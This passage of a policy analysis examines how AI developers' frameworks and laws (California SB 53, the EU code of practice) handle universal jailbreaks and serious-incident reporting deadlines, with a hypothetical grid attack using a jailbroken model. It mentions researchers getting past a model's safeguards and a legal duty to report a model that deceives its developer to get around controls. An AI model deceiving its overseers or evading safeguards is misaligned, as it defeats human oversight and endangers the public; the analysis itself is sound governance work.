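The first exception is the most important for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak doesn't change what a model can do. Suppose OpenAI released a model in January, after its experts needed 60 hours to find a universal jailbreak. By June, people are sharing one online that works in five minutes. The model's capabilities haven't changed, so the six-monthly check alone wouldn't require an update, even though the safeguards that made the release acceptable no longer work well.

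This case could fall under OpenAI's promise to reassess a model when something has materially undermined the company's reasons for accepting the risk. OpenAI's examples include a serious incident and new integrations that increase the risk, but not a widely shared jailbreak. Such a jailbreak would surely qualify on a sensible reading, but a busy manager could conclude that nothing on the list had happened. Adding the publication of a universal jailbreak to the examples would remove the doubt with almost no effort.

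The company may also run lighter, optional tests when it updates a model or has reason to think that a model's risks have changed. These could be the most practical way to keep a decision to accept a risk up to date, since repeating a known attack on the live system every week takes much less work than a full risk assessment.

Anthropic reviews its earlier judgements in its regular Risk Reports. The August 2026 edition raised the estimated risk from misaligned AI from very low to low. It covered only the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web. Anthropic can also publish information before its next report, as it did in October when it described the unintended actions.

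### Incident-reporting deadlines

Laws also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Deadlines in the EU's code of practice start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in a serious incident.

| Where | What happened | Deadline for the first report |
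|---|---|---|
| California | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| California | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| EU | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| EU | A death | 10 days |
| EU | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

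In California, the 24-hour report goes to the appropriate authority, such as the police. In the EU, companies update their first report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Suppose criminals use a jailbroken model to shut down a regional power grid on 1 March, and the developer discovers its model's role on 10 March. A company that follows the EU code would have to report the attack by 12 March. In California, it would have until 25 March if the attack had caused a catastrophe and nobody was still in imminent danger. California law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If the damage came to $200 million and nobody was hurt, the company might not have to report the attack to California.

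When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, nobody had reported any damage, so neither set of deadlines required Anthropic to tell a government by a certain date. California law does cover one kind of near miss. Even if nobody has been hurt, a developer must report a model that, outside a test, deceives the developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The law contains no similar duty for a universal jailbreak, even if it would let thousands of people reach the same dangerous abilities.

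Legislators have a reason for the difference. Researchers find jailbreaks constantly, and a duty to report every one would overwhelm a small government office with trivial cases. A severity rating could solve this if officials trusted it. The law could, for instance, require a report within two days for jailbreaks rated in the top two levels. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to meet any reporting deadlines that apply, but it sets none of its own for telling a government about a jailbreak it has found that nobody has yet misused.
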